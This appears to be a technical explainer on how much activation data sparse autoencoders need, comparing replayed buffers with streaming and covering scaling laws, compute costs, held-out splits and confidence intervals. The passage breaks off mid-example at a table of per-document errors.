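In the longest runs, the number of stored activations an SAE needs before its score plateaus doubles each time its width doubles, so it stays at about 1,250 per latent for all four widths. Since 32 latents are active at a time, the average latent fires on about 40,000 of the stored activations. With 640 million presentations, only the widest SAE needs fewer than 1,250 stored activations per latent. In the shortest runs all four widths need fewer, but partly because their scores plateau at a lower level. With 128 million presentations, the widest SAE reaches its plateau with only 16 million stored activations,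 but that plateau is almost five points lower than with ten times as many presentations.

The figure of 1,250 may not carry over to other models or levels of sparsity. If it did, the GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, with about 1,600 stored activations per latent, would have had enough data, but their Qwen SAEs, with about 350, would not. Sharma's SAE had only 48 per latent and still scored very well on test images, but it used a different sparsity method on a different kind of data and may have nearly copied its input.

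### More passes over the same buffer

The comparisons so far hold the number of presentations fixed and show what a researcher loses by using fewer unique activations. A researcher with a fixed buffer also has to decide whether to stop training or make more passes over it. The published scores answer that question in one case.

Two runs with 128k latents used a buffer of 160 million activations, one training on 640 million activations in total and the other on 1.28 billion, counting repeats. The shorter run made four passes over the buffer and had a held-out score of at most 71.1%, the best in its group. The longer run made eight passes and scored within half a point of 72.0%, so at least 71.5%. Doubling the passes therefore came with a gain of at least 0.4 points, but the longer run also lowered its learning rate more gradually, which may account for some of the gain.

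For 16k latents, 32 and 64 passes over 20 million activations both gave scores on the plateau, so this much replay neither helped nor hurt much. The table doesn't show whether a very small buffer reaches its best held-out score early and then gets worse, because the runs with the smallest buffers all have the same number of passes.

### Missing features explain little of the loss

A natural explanation for the poor scores of small buffers is that they lack many features. But we can put a rough limit on how much this could matter for variance explained. For a feature with frequency p, the expected share of held-out activations that contain it when the buffer does not is

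p × (1 − p)^U

The product is largest, at about 0.37 / U, when p = 1/U, because more common features are rarely missing from the buffer and rarer ones seldom occur in the held-out text. If all 16k latents in a well-trained SAE stood for features with this worst-case frequency, and the buffer held a million independent activations, the missing features would together turn up in at most 16,000 × 0.37 / 1,000,000, or 0.6%, of held-out activations.

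The measured loss was 5.9 percentage points. Clustering within documents could make the limit several times higher, but each missing feature would still be only one of about 32 active on its activation. Most of the loss must therefore come from features that occur in the buffer but that the SAE learned badly, or from latents it used to fit particular activations.

Fitting noise in the decoder directions would not explain the whole rise in held-out error either. Under the assumptions behind the 2n/N estimate in the previous section, it would raise held-out error by about n/U, which is 1.6% for 16k latents and a million activations. The measured rise in unexplained variance was 16%. The 1.6% estimate is probably too low, for the reasons given in that section, and it leaves out latents that memorise single activations. Koriagin and colleagues' experiment does not separate these causes.

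The plateau is weak evidence that an SAE has learned rare features. A feature that occurs once in 10 million activations contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so an SAE can reach its best score without learning it. A researcher looking for rare features may need a much larger buffer than the one at which variance explained levels off.

### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in other settings, always with 32k latents. The best scores were 71.3% in layer 5 and 69.7% in layer 25 of the same model, compared with 68.1% in layer 15. The scores levelled off in the same way in both layers, and also for TopK SAEs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

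With 640 million presentations, the plateau started at 40 million stored activations whether the sparsity method was BatchTopK, TopK or JumpReLU. The JumpReLU SAE used about 100 latents per activation instead of 32, which probably explains much of its higher score of 76.3%. Its result is also the only hint that the threshold might hold at another level of sparsity, and it comes from a single width. The experiment did not include ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which Bricken and colleagues used when they recommended against repeating data.

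The type of text made a difference. The table shows the held-out variance explained for SAEs trained and scored on mathematical web pages or on Python code, with 640 million presentations each:

| Stored activations | Passes | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 32 | 65.2% | 70.8% |
| 40M | 16 | 66.1% | 71.2% |
| 80M | 8 | 66.5% | 71.4% |
| 640M | 1 | 66.7% | 71.6% |

Passing the half-point test takes 40 million activations for Python and 80 million for mathematics. With the smallest buffer in the table, results are 1.5 points worse on mathematics and 0.7 points worse on Python. So a buffer size that works for general web text may be too small for a specialised collection.

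The buffer size needed also depends on the tolerance. Lowering the limit from 0.5 points to 0.25 doubles the buffer needed for FineWeb at 640 million presentations for three of the four widths. For the 16k SAE, half a point of the total variance is about 1.4% of the unexplained variance, which is comparable to some of the differences between training and test error in the previous section.

### Interpretability scores

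Reconstruction could level off while the latents are still improving, so Koriagin and colleagues checked by running SAEBench on 24 of the SAEs, covering three widths and eight buffer sizes at 640 million presentations.

Automated interpretability scores were high throughout. These scores measure how well a language model can describe what a latent responds to and then use the description to predict where it fires. They came close to their best values at 40, 160 and 160 million stored activations for the three widths, while variance explained plateaued at 20, 40 and 80 million. The latents therefore kept getting slightly easier to describe after reconstruction had plateaued.

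Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a known concept, changed little with buffer size. Feature absorption happens when a latent for a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to fire on some words because more specific latents for those words represent the feature instead. Lower absorption is better, but it did not fall steadily as the buffer grew, and it rose for the SAEs with 32k and 64k latents. More varied data gave better reconstructions but, by this measure, slightly less cleanly separated features.

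These thresholds are approximate. Each one is the smallest buffer whose score differs from the best value by no more than 5% of that score's observed range. When a score hardly varies, this margin is so small that chance can decide which buffer qualifies. Even for reconstruction error, this test selects a buffer of 80 million for the 16k SAE, four times the size the half-point rule selects.

### How much is a repeated activation worth?

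Koriagin and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a formula that converts repeated activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones. They took it from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who studied repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. The derivation assumes that each repeat of the data is worth a fixed fraction q of the one before. If the first pass over U activations is worth U, then R further passes bring the total to

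U + U × (q + q² + … + q^R) = U × [1 + q(1 − q^R) / (1 − q)]

We now define the repetition scale R* as q / (1 − q). When q is close to 1, q^R is approximately e^(−R/R*), which gives the effective count:

U_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The approximation works fairly well even when q is not very close to 1. With q = 0.75, R* is 3, and five passes over one unit of data are worth 3.05 units by the exact sum and 3.21 by the formula.

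If R is much smaller than R*, the effective count nearly equals the number of presentations, and a repeated activation is worth almost as much as a fresh one. When R equals R*, repeats are worth 63% as much as fresh data on average. With many more passes, the count approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*), and further replay adds almost nothing.

The fitted law for variance explained then subtracts two penalties from a maximum score:

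variance explained = 0.760 − 0.328 × n^(−0.486) − 0.440 × U_eff^(−0.477)

The first penalty is for the limited number of latents, n, and the second is for limited data. Koriagin and colleagues also let the repetition scale depend on the width:

R* = 103.3 × n^(−0.526)

The published constants match the measured scores only if n is in thousands of latents and U_eff is in millions of activations. If both are counted individually, the law gives about 76% for every run, higher than any run scored. In the correct units, R* is about 24 for 16k latents and 8 for 128k. A simpler version of the law, with a repetition scale of 13.7 for every width, fit the 96 scores clearly worse.

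### A worked example at two widths

Take a buffer of 20 million activations and 1.28 billion presentations. The SAE makes 64 passes, so R is 63. For 16k latents,

U_eff = 20 × [1 + 24.03 × (1 − e^(−63/24.03))] ≈ 466 million

The variance explained is then 0.760 − 0.0852 − 0.0235 = 0.6513. With 1.28 billion fresh activations, the last penalty falls to 0.0145 and the variance explained is 0.6603. The table repeats the calculation for 128k latents.

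| | 16k latents | 128k latents |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition scale R* | 24 | 8 |
| Effective count for 64 passes over 20M | 466M | 181M |
| Variance explained, fresh activations | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| Variance explained, 64 passes over 20M | 65.1% | 69.2% |
| Loss from replay, in percentage points | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The wider SAE loses about two and a half times as much as the narrower one. It has eight times as many latents to fit with the same 20 million activations. Under the law, its effective activation count is less than half the narrower SAE's and close to its ceiling of 181 million, so more passes would not help. It still explains more of the variance than the narrower SAE does with entirely fresh data.

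These values come from a fitted law, and the measurements differ somewhat. The 16k SAE with this buffer passed the plateau test, so its measured loss is at most 0.5 points, while the law gives 0.9. The measured best scores, 65.3% and 72.0%, each differ from the law's values for fresh data by more than half a point.

Across all 96 runs, the law's typical error is 0.48 points, close to the tolerance that defines the plateau. The fitted curve gave the same buffer size as the measurements in six of the twelve groups and twice that size in the other six. Choosing buffers from the curve would therefore have wasted some storage but not lowered the scores.

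Koriagin and colleagues also tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit. It is most reliable within the range of settings used to fit it. Constants fitted to the shortest and longest runs predicted the scores at 640 million presentations with a typical error of 0.31 points. Constants fitted to the three narrower widths predicted the scores well at 128k latents in the longest runs, but less well in the shorter ones, where that SAE had not finished learning.

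### What experiments on repeated text add

Language-model researchers have studied repetition for longer because they expect to run short of new text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes. With the same computation, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over its text had a final held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained entirely on new text. Their fitted repetition scale was 15.4, between the values for SAEs with 16k and 128k latents.

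The similarity is suggestive, but there is no particular reason for the numbers on the two scales to match, because a language model learns to predict the next token and an SAE learns to reconstruct a vector through a bottleneck.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that, among language models that had processed the same total number of tokens, those with fewer unique tokens had a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss. Ranking the models by training loss would have put them in the wrong order. If SAEs behave the same way, a researcher who chose a buffer by its training score would tend to choose one that is too small.

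Under the effective-count formula, another pass can help or have no effect, but it can never do harm. This weakness matters more as replay increases. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that the formula was wrong for extreme repetition. In some of their runs, including one set with 44 passes, the held-out loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. They left such runs out of the fit, reasoning that a researcher could stop training earlier.

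In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the harm from repetition directly by comparing repeated runs with a single pass over the same text and a single pass over fresh text of the same total length. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. But of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than that single pass, an outcome the effective-count formula cannot represent. When they replaced the formula with a separate penalty for repetition, the typical error of the fit fell from 13% to 3%.

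The penalty for repeating data grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. With the amount of text held fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Wider SAEs also have fewer unique examples per weight, so they too get less from each repeat.

The order of the repeats and how evenly they are spread across the data also matter. Language models did much worse when Chai and Xiong replayed one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, even though each token appeared the same number of times. Koriagin and colleagues made repeated passes over the whole buffer, so their results may be too optimistic for training code that loads part of a buffer and reuses it before loading more. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, a study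 from Anthropic, found that repeating a small fraction of the text many times could make the held-out loss rise midway through training, even though most of the text was new.

### How far the SAE results reach

The 96 runs are strong evidence that moderate replay barely harms held-out reconstruction for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of one language model. With eight passes, scores stayed within half a point of the best in every group, and for narrower SAEs this held for up to 64 passes. The result does not depend on the fitted law, and smaller experiments on other layers, models and text support it.

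Koriagin and colleagues report no scores on the training activations, so the runs do not measure memorisation. Two SAEs with the same held-out score could have very different generalisation gaps if one fits its buffer much more closely. Measuring the gap would require scoring each SAE on a sample of its own buffer as well as on the held-out tokens, ideally after each pass. If the training error kept falling while the held-out error stayed level, the SAE would be memorising without visibly harming its reconstructions of new activations.

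Each of the 96 scores comes from a single training run, so the size of chance variation is unknown. This uncertainty matters for the exact buffer sizes, which depend on differences of half a point, but much less for the drops of six to eight points with the smallest buffers. The plateau is unlikely to be due to chance, because the pattern is consistent across widths and training lengths.

The training settings may have helped too. All the runs used weight decay, and the BatchTopK runs had an extra loss term to revive latents that had stopped firing. Bricken and colleagues instead reset dead latents at fixed points in training. If repeated data harms training partly by leaving latents unused, this difference could explain why the two groups give opposite advice. Nobody can confirm this from the published results, because the two studies also differ in the model, layer and sparsity method.

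The main experiment used a single sparsity level, an L0 of 32 active latents. A higher L0 gives each latent more examples in the same buffer, which could make replay safer, but it also lets the SAE fit each stored activation more closely. Only runs at several values of L0 could show which effect is larger.

A buffer large enough for reconstruction may still be too small for reproducible features. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that reconstruction often came close to its final level well before the features did. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million.

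## How does streaming fresh activations avoid repetition, and what does it cost?

Streaming generates activations while the SAE is training and discards each one after use, so the SAE never trains on the same activation twice. It needs only a few gigabytes of storage, but the model has to process new text for every training step. Streaming can also let researchers estimate the expected error without a separate test set, although small details of the data pipeline can make that estimate inaccurate.

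### From text to training batches

The training code reads documents, converts them to tokens and packs the tokens into fixed-length passages. It then runs the model on a group of passages and records the activations at one layer. The model's own weights stay frozen. SAELens stops the model at the chosen layer to save compute, because later layers cannot affect the activations.

The interpretability company Goodfire notes in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that collecting activations for an SAE needs only "prefill", in which the model processes many tokens of existing text in parallel. The model can skip the stage that generates text one token at a time.

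The activations go into a buffer in memory. The SAELens documentation describes how the code fills the buffer, shuffles it, uses half for training batches and keeps the other half. The code then refills the empty half with new activations and shuffles again. With the settings in SAELens' *Training SAEs*, the buffer holds 262,144 activations from 1,024 passages (64 groups of 16 passages, each 256 tokens long).

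Each activation has a 50% chance of leaving the buffer in every cycle. It therefore stays for two cycles on average, and about one in a thousand is still there after ten. This spreads the tokens of a passage over many batches.

The open-source training library *dictionary_learning*, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, also refreshes its buffer when it is half empty. In their example, the buffer holds activations from 30,000 passages at a time. They follow an approach that Neel Nanda used in a replication of Anthropic's work. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* describes a stream of activations shuffled across passages and across positions within them.

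### Why neighbouring tokens need mixing

Tokens from the same passage share a topic, a language and often a style, so their activations push the SAE's weights in similar directions. A batch made of whole passages contains less independent information than its size suggests. If ρ is the correlation between the pushes from two tokens in the same passage, and each activation shares its batch with s others from its own passage on average, then

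effective batch size ≈ B / (1 + sρ)

Suppose B is 4,096 and ρ is 0.1, a value we made up for illustration. Without shuffling, the batch consists of 16 whole passages of 256 tokens, so s is 255 and the batch is equivalent to about 155 independent activations. With the SAELens buffer described above, s falls to about 2.7 and the batch is equivalent to about 3,200. The SAE's training step takes the same amount of compute in both cases.

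Using shorter passages also reduces the problem, because each batch then contains more of them. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, but this means the SAE never trains on activations from further into a document. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, computes activations as it needs them, and its documentation describes no shuffling buffer. One of its example commands, run on a machine with eight GPUs, would combine 64 passages of 2,048 tokens in each update, so each batch would contain many different passages even without shuffling.

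The practical evidence for shuffling is mixed. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post about one-layer language models, describes runs that normally used a shuffled buffer of about 524,000 tokens. Its author expected training to get much worse without shuffling, but the three SAEs trained without it looked better than the rest. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and activations in a one-layer model may depend more on the current token, and less on the rest of the passage, than those in a deep model. Shuffling is a sensible default, but its benefit probably varies with the model and the batch size.

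### Using the training loss as a held-out score

The sample error is an unbiased estimate of the expected error for a fixed model, and although an SAE changes throughout training, we can treat it as fixed for the length of one batch. Its weights before step t depend only on the batches before t. If batch t is an independent draw from the same distribution, then

average over possible batches of [error on batch t, using the weights before step t] = expected error with those weights

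The code therefore has to compute the error before it updates the weights, which is the usual order in training. After the update, the SAE has fitted that batch, so its error on that batch is slightly too low. When training replays activations, the equation fails from the second pass onwards, because the weights already depend on them.

Some practitioners rely on this argument. In a reply on the page *All of Jakub Smékal's Comments + Replies*, Joseph Bloom, a developer of SAELens, wrote that he evaluated SAEs on new prompts from the buffer rather than on a separate test set. He wasn't worried about overfitting because his training runs used less than one pass over OpenWebText. The example evaluators in the SAELens documentation also take the next batches from the training stream. Training then skips those batches, so the scores cover activations the SAE has never trained on.

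The logged training loss may still be the wrong metric. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues call the training loss a useful proxy for SAE quality, but their loss adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. A researcher who wants to measure variance explained needs to log the squared error separately and pool it over many batches.

The SAE measured in the training log can also differ from the finished one. BatchTopK SAEs, for example, switch to a fixed threshold after training. Koriagin and colleagues lowered k from 128 to its final value over the first tenth of training in their TopK and BatchTopK runs, so the errors logged early come from a much less sparse SAE.

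### When the estimate is too low or too high

A dataset can run out and start again without anyone noticing. One SAELens example trains an SAE on activations from film reviews, and its loader goes back to the first review after the last without warning. The 25,000 training reviews, at 256 tokens each, give 6.4 million activations. The example uses only 500,000, so it finishes within the first pass. If a researcher copied the loader and trained on 1.28 billion activations, the SAE would make 200 passes through the reviews while the code still appeared to be streaming.

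The resulting bias may be small. This SAE has 6,144 latents, so the 2n/N estimate from an earlier section gives a generalisation gap of about 0.2% of the noise. That estimate is probably too low. Counting the documents used and stopping at the end of the dataset avoids the problem.

Repeated text can have a similar effect within a single pass. If a fraction f of the stream consists of copies of earlier documents, and the SAE's error on those copies is lower by g, then the logged error is too low by f × g. With 10% copies and a 5% lower error on them, the bias is 0.5%. Copies bias the estimate only if they are more common in the dataset than in the text the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A licence notice that appears on thousands of web pages will appear on future pages too, so it belongs in the expected error.

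Padding is another source of near-copies in the film review example, which pads short reviews to 256 tokens and keeps the activations at the padded positions. Those activations are probably very similar and easy to reconstruct, so they could lower the average error without any improvement on real text.

Shuffling weakens the guarantee because it separates tokens from the same passage, so a new activation can come from a passage the SAE has already trained on. On average, when the buffer releases an activation, the SAE has already trained on just under half of the others from that passage. Keeping whole passages in a single batch avoids this but makes the effective batch smaller. Even then, a long document can supply several passages. A comment in the SAELens code lists limiting the number of tokens from the same context as a remaining fix.

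The same difficulty arises outside language. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind. They had 2.39 billion activations for the layer they studied, taken from 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals, and did not reuse any. Weather usually changes little in six hours, so an activation that is new to the SAE can closely resemble one it has already fitted. They describe the error curve as a validation error in the text but as a training loss in the caption. The two would nearly agree in a single pass over independent data, but could differ enough to matter with weather data.

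Averaging the log over a whole run has the opposite effect, because it includes earlier and worse versions of the SAE. In the earlier example, a mean estimated from ten activations had an error of 1.1σ² on new ones. Suppose we process the ten activations one at a time and, starting with the second, score each against the mean of those before it. The scores average 1.31σ², which is higher than the final estimate's error. Each score fairly measures the estimate at that time, but the average isn't the error of any single estimate.

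A researcher can avoid most of this by averaging only over the end of training, when the SAE is changing slowly. The last 1% of a run with 1.28 billion activations still contains 12.8 million of them. The errors from a biased average and a silent restart could also partly cancel, so the pipeline could be faulty even if the logged number looks plausible.

### Storage

An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries and takes up 8 KiB at two bytes per entry. Storing the 1.28 billion activations in the longest runs by Koriagin and colleagues would therefore take 9.54 TiB. The 20 million activations that were enough for their narrowest SAE would take 152.6 GiB, and the 160 million that were enough for their widest would take 1.19 TiB. A streaming buffer of 262,144 activations takes 2 GiB, however long the run is.

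Storage also grows with the number of layers. Another of EleutherAI's example commands trains SAEs on every second layer of Llama-3-8B, 16 in total. Storing 1.28 billion activations from each layer would take about 153 TiB. A streaming run can collect activations from all 16 layers in the same model pass.

Reading stored activations also takes time. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM* describes a project that kept 300 million GPT-2 activations in cloud storage and read them at about 550 megabytes per second. At that speed, reading 9.54 TiB would take 5.3 hours. Replaying 152.6 GiB for 64 passes means reading the same total amount, but a set of that size can fit on a fast local disk or in the memory of a large server.

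### Computing cost

Let G be the cost of producing one activation with the model, and S the cost of training the SAE on it. Streaming pays both costs for each of the P presentations. Replay pays G only once for each of the U stored activations, but still pays S for every presentation. Ignoring the cost of reading and writing,

streaming cost / replay cost = P(G + S) / (UG + PS)

If we write g for G / S and E for the number of passes, P / U, this becomes

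(g + 1) / (g / E + 1)

If a model pass takes ten times as much compute as an SAE step, and the SAE makes 64 passes over 20 million activations, the ratio of streaming's compute to replay's is 11 / (10/64 + 1), or about 9.5. The table compares the options for this case, with replay's compute set to 1.

| Method | Activations stored at once | Storage | Tokens the model processes | Relative computing cost |
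|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 262,144 | 2 GiB | 1.28 billion | 9.5 |
| Storing once and using once | 1.28 billion | 9.54 TiB | 1.28 billion | 9.5 |
| Replay, 64 passes | 20 million | 152.6 GiB | 20 million | 1 |

The ratio cannot exceed either E or g + 1. If the SAE step takes most of the compute, avoiding model passes saves little, however many times the SAE replays the buffer. Koriagin and colleagues gave the formula but did not measure running times, so real savings could differ.

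A rough count of arithmetic operations shows how much the SAE's width matters. The first 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3.5 billion weights, and processing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 7 billion. Training an SAE without special code for sparse vectors takes about 10 × n × d operations per activation. For 16k latents that is about 0.67 billion, so g is about 10, as in the example. For 128k latents it is about 5.4 billion, so g is only 1.3. The widest SAE also needed a larger buffer, which left room for only 8 passes, and the ratio falls to about 2.

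Training several SAEs at once reduces the difference further, because they can share each model pass. With m SAEs of the same size, the ratio is

(g + m) / (g / E + m)

With g = 10 and 64 passes, streaming takes about 9.5 times as much compute as replay for one SAE, and about 2.0 times as much for ten. EleutherAI warns that computing activations as needed makes it slower to try different settings, since the library must recompute them for each trial. This applies to trials run one after another, but the training function in *dictionary_learning* accepts a list of SAE configurations, so a researcher with enough memory can run many of them on one stream.

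If the code doesn't store activations, it must run the model again each time it reuses a document. This takes as much compute as running the model on new text and is no more useful for training, so the only good reason to do it is a shortage of text.

### The scale of large runs

Large SAE projects have often used more activations than would be practical to store. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. At Llama's 8 KiB per activation, storing them would take 298 TiB, and GPT-4's activations may well be larger. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on 2 billion tokens at 19 places in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Storing these activations at two bytes per entry would still take about 35 TiB.

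The 10 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues collected would take up only about 9.3 TiB at two bytes per entry, because each was an eighth as long as Llama's.

Wider SAEs also need longer training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of latents, n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the width therefore required about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. They expect this trend to break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

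In the longest runs by Koriagin and colleagues, doubling the width doubled the number of unique activations needed. If both trends held for the same model, the number of useful passes would fall by about a fifth with each doubling. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the trends come from different models and different definitions of "enough". But it suggests replay would save a smaller share of the compute for the widest SAEs, even though they need the most storage.

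### Choosing a method

Streaming is the best choice when text is plentiful and a researcher wants to train many SAEs at the same time, or SAEs for many layers. It also suits a search for rare features, because each new document may contain one. If storage is limited or the text distribution changes during a project, streaming may be the only practical option.

Storing activations and using each one once per run takes the most disk space, but it is useful when several experiments will use the same set at different times. Every SAE trains on identical data, which makes comparisons cleaner, and the researcher doesn't have to run the model for training data again after the first run. With stored activations, the older SAELens code will not start a run if the disk holds fewer activations than the run needs, which prevents it from replaying a small set by accident.

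Replay makes the most sense for a single, fairly narrow SAE on a large model, where running the model takes most of the compute and moderate repetition barely lowers the held-out score. Replay is also worth considering when the data has run out. MacMillan and Ouellette needed at least 20 of their 40 years of weather data for the error to level off, and some of their sparser SAEs still had many dead latents at the end of training. Further passes might have revived some of them, though MacMillan and Ouellette did not test this. Anyone who uses replay has to set aside held-out activations before training, because the training loss is no longer a fair score once the second pass begins.

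## How should held-out activations be chosen and scored?

Researchers need to split the data by whole documents or images when they make a held-out set. Shuffling all the stored activations and setting some aside is easier, but it fails because most of the held-out activations are then closely related to ones in the training set. Researchers also need to choose test text that matches the problem they want to detect.

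### Splitting by document or image

Activations from the same passage resemble one another. Suppose we hold out a random 1% of the tokens in a set of 128-token passages. The average held-out token then has about 126 tokens from its own passage in the training set. A latent that has memorised something peculiar to that passage also helps to reconstruct the held-out token. It would be useless on a new passage, so the measured generalisation gap is too small.

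The same applies to images. Sharma split the aircraft photographs 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets before extracting 49 activations from each photograph. If Sharma had instead split the activations at random in those proportions, each test activation would have shared its image with about 38 training activations on average. Some data should be held out in larger units. For the weather activations in the previous section, holding out whole years would be safer than holding out single time steps.

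Splitting by document can still put near-duplicates in both the training and held-out sets, and this biases the held-out score much as repeated text can bias a streaming estimate. If 20% of the held-out text has a copy in the training set, and the SAE reconstructs those copies as well as its training text, a gap of 5 percentage points between training and held-out scores will be measured as 4. To prevent this, researchers can group documents that share many long runs of words and assign each group to one side of the split.

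Koriagin and colleagues do not describe checking their buffers for near-duplicates of the held-out text. A larger buffer is more likely to contain a copy of a held-out document, so copies could have slightly exaggerated the benefit of fresh activations.

### Three kinds of test text

A lower score on new text can have several causes, and the choice of test text determines which of them can contribute.

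| Test text | Example for an SAE trained on the Pile | What can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| New documents from the training corpus | Unused Pile documents | The generalisation gap |
| Another general corpus | OpenWebText | The gap, plus differences between the collections |
| A new domain | Chat conversations | The gap, plus distribution shift |

Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data an SAE was trained on and the kind it is used on. Karvonen et al. and Brzozowski and Chung both train SAEs on the Pile and score them on OpenWebText. This is a reasonable way to rank SAEs that had the same training data, but measuring how much an SAE has memorised also requires a score on Pile documents it wasn't trained on.

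Here is an invented example, with variance explained for three SAEs trained on web pages:

| SAE | Training pages | New web pages | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 79.5% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 71% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A researcher who skips the middle column sees the same ten-point drop for A and B, and might blame memorisation for both. Collecting more web pages would help B but barely help A, which needs chat data. C shows no drop but does no better on chat than the others, so it may be undertrained or too narrow. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake and miss B's nine-point generalisation gap, if B scored 80% on a different, easier corpus.

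### How much shift costs

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. One used text from the Pile and the other used chat conversations from LmSys-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, and the researchers put both datasets into the model's chat format. They then scored each SAE on both kinds of text.

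| Trained on | Scored on | Variance explained | L0 | Splice cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 75 | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 71 | 0.616 |

As in the earlier example with texts A and B, averaging cancels out differences in difficulty. The SAEs explain 81.0% of the variance on familiar text and 74.8% on unfamiliar text, so shift increases the unexplained variance by about a third. Both SAEs also use more latents on unfamiliar text, which would normally improve reconstruction, so a comparison at equal L0 would probably show a larger loss.

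Memorisation can explain very little of this loss, since the 2n/N estimate from an earlier section gives a generalisation gap of about 0.02% of the noise. The scores come from only 20 texts of 2,048 tokens and one SAE per dataset, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

The loss on a particular concept can be much larger than the average loss. Kissane and colleagues also reconstructed the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to dedicate a latent to them.

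*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also supports this. It compares SAEs trained on a single specialised domain with Gemma Scope's general ones, and finds that the specialised SAEs explain about 15–20% more variance at every L0. Some of that gap may come from other differences in how the two teams trained their SAEs. In their maths and Python experiments, Koriagin and colleagues trained and scored each SAE on the same domain, so those experiments do not measure shift.

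Held-out activations can come from a different model as well as different text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on a GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining documents, then applied it to chat conversations in later versions of the model that had received further training. A poor score there could come from the new text or the new weights. Scoring the SAE on both kinds of text in both the base and later models would separate the two.

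Reconstruction can also remain accurate under distribution shift while an individual latent loses its meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features of Gemma 2 SAEs detect answerability across domains, using several datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. A researcher who wants to rely on one latent in a new domain needs this kind of test as well as a reconstruction score.

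### Keeping the test set for the end

Using the test set to choose an SAE's width or sparsity tends to make the chosen SAE's test score too high. Suppose nine SAEs are equally good, but chance moves each one's test score by about 0.2 percentage points. The best of the nine scores will be about 0.3 points too high on average. This bias shrinks if the SAEs differ in quality and grows with the number of settings tried. Choosing the SAE on the validation documents and scoring only that one on the test documents removes the bias.

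*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), for example, uses only validation data to compare three widths and three values of k, with three training seeds per combination. At the largest width, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the mean squared error from 1.35 to 0.89. But averaged over the widths, the same change made latents for rare features 14.8 percentage points less sensitive in a test with paraphrased text. Researchers therefore can't choose k by reconstruction error alone, even on validation data, and need to fix L0 in advance or use another criterion.

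The same care applies to everything else a researcher fits or adjusts. Delisle and Tan used separate sets of WikiText articles to calibrate their methods, to rank latents and for validation, and two more sets, one to write descriptions of latents and one to test them. If a test score prompts a change to the SAE, the test documents have become validation data, and the final score should be measured on new documents.

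### Confidence intervals from documents

Treating every token as independent makes a score look far more certain than it is. Suppose a test set has a million tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that errors within a document have a correlation of 0.05. The set then carries as much information as about

1,000,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 19,600

independent tokens, and the true standard error is about seven times the one calculated from a million.

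The bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of the correlation. For each document, the code stores the same four totals it needs for exact pooling over batches. It then draws as many documents as the original set contains, at random and with replacement, adds up their totals, and calculates variance explained. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Delisle and Tan resampled 75 articles in this way to estimate the uncertainty in their rankings of latents.

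There is also a short formula. Let Eᵢ be the total squared error on document i, Tᵢ its total squared distance from the overall mean, F the pooled FVU and n the number of documents. Then

standard error of F ≈ √(n / (n − 1) × Σ(Eᵢ − F × Tᵢ)²) / ΣTᵢ

The following four documents are too few for a real test, but they show how it works:

| Document | Squared distance | Error of SAE A | Error of SAE B |
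|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 27 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 36 |

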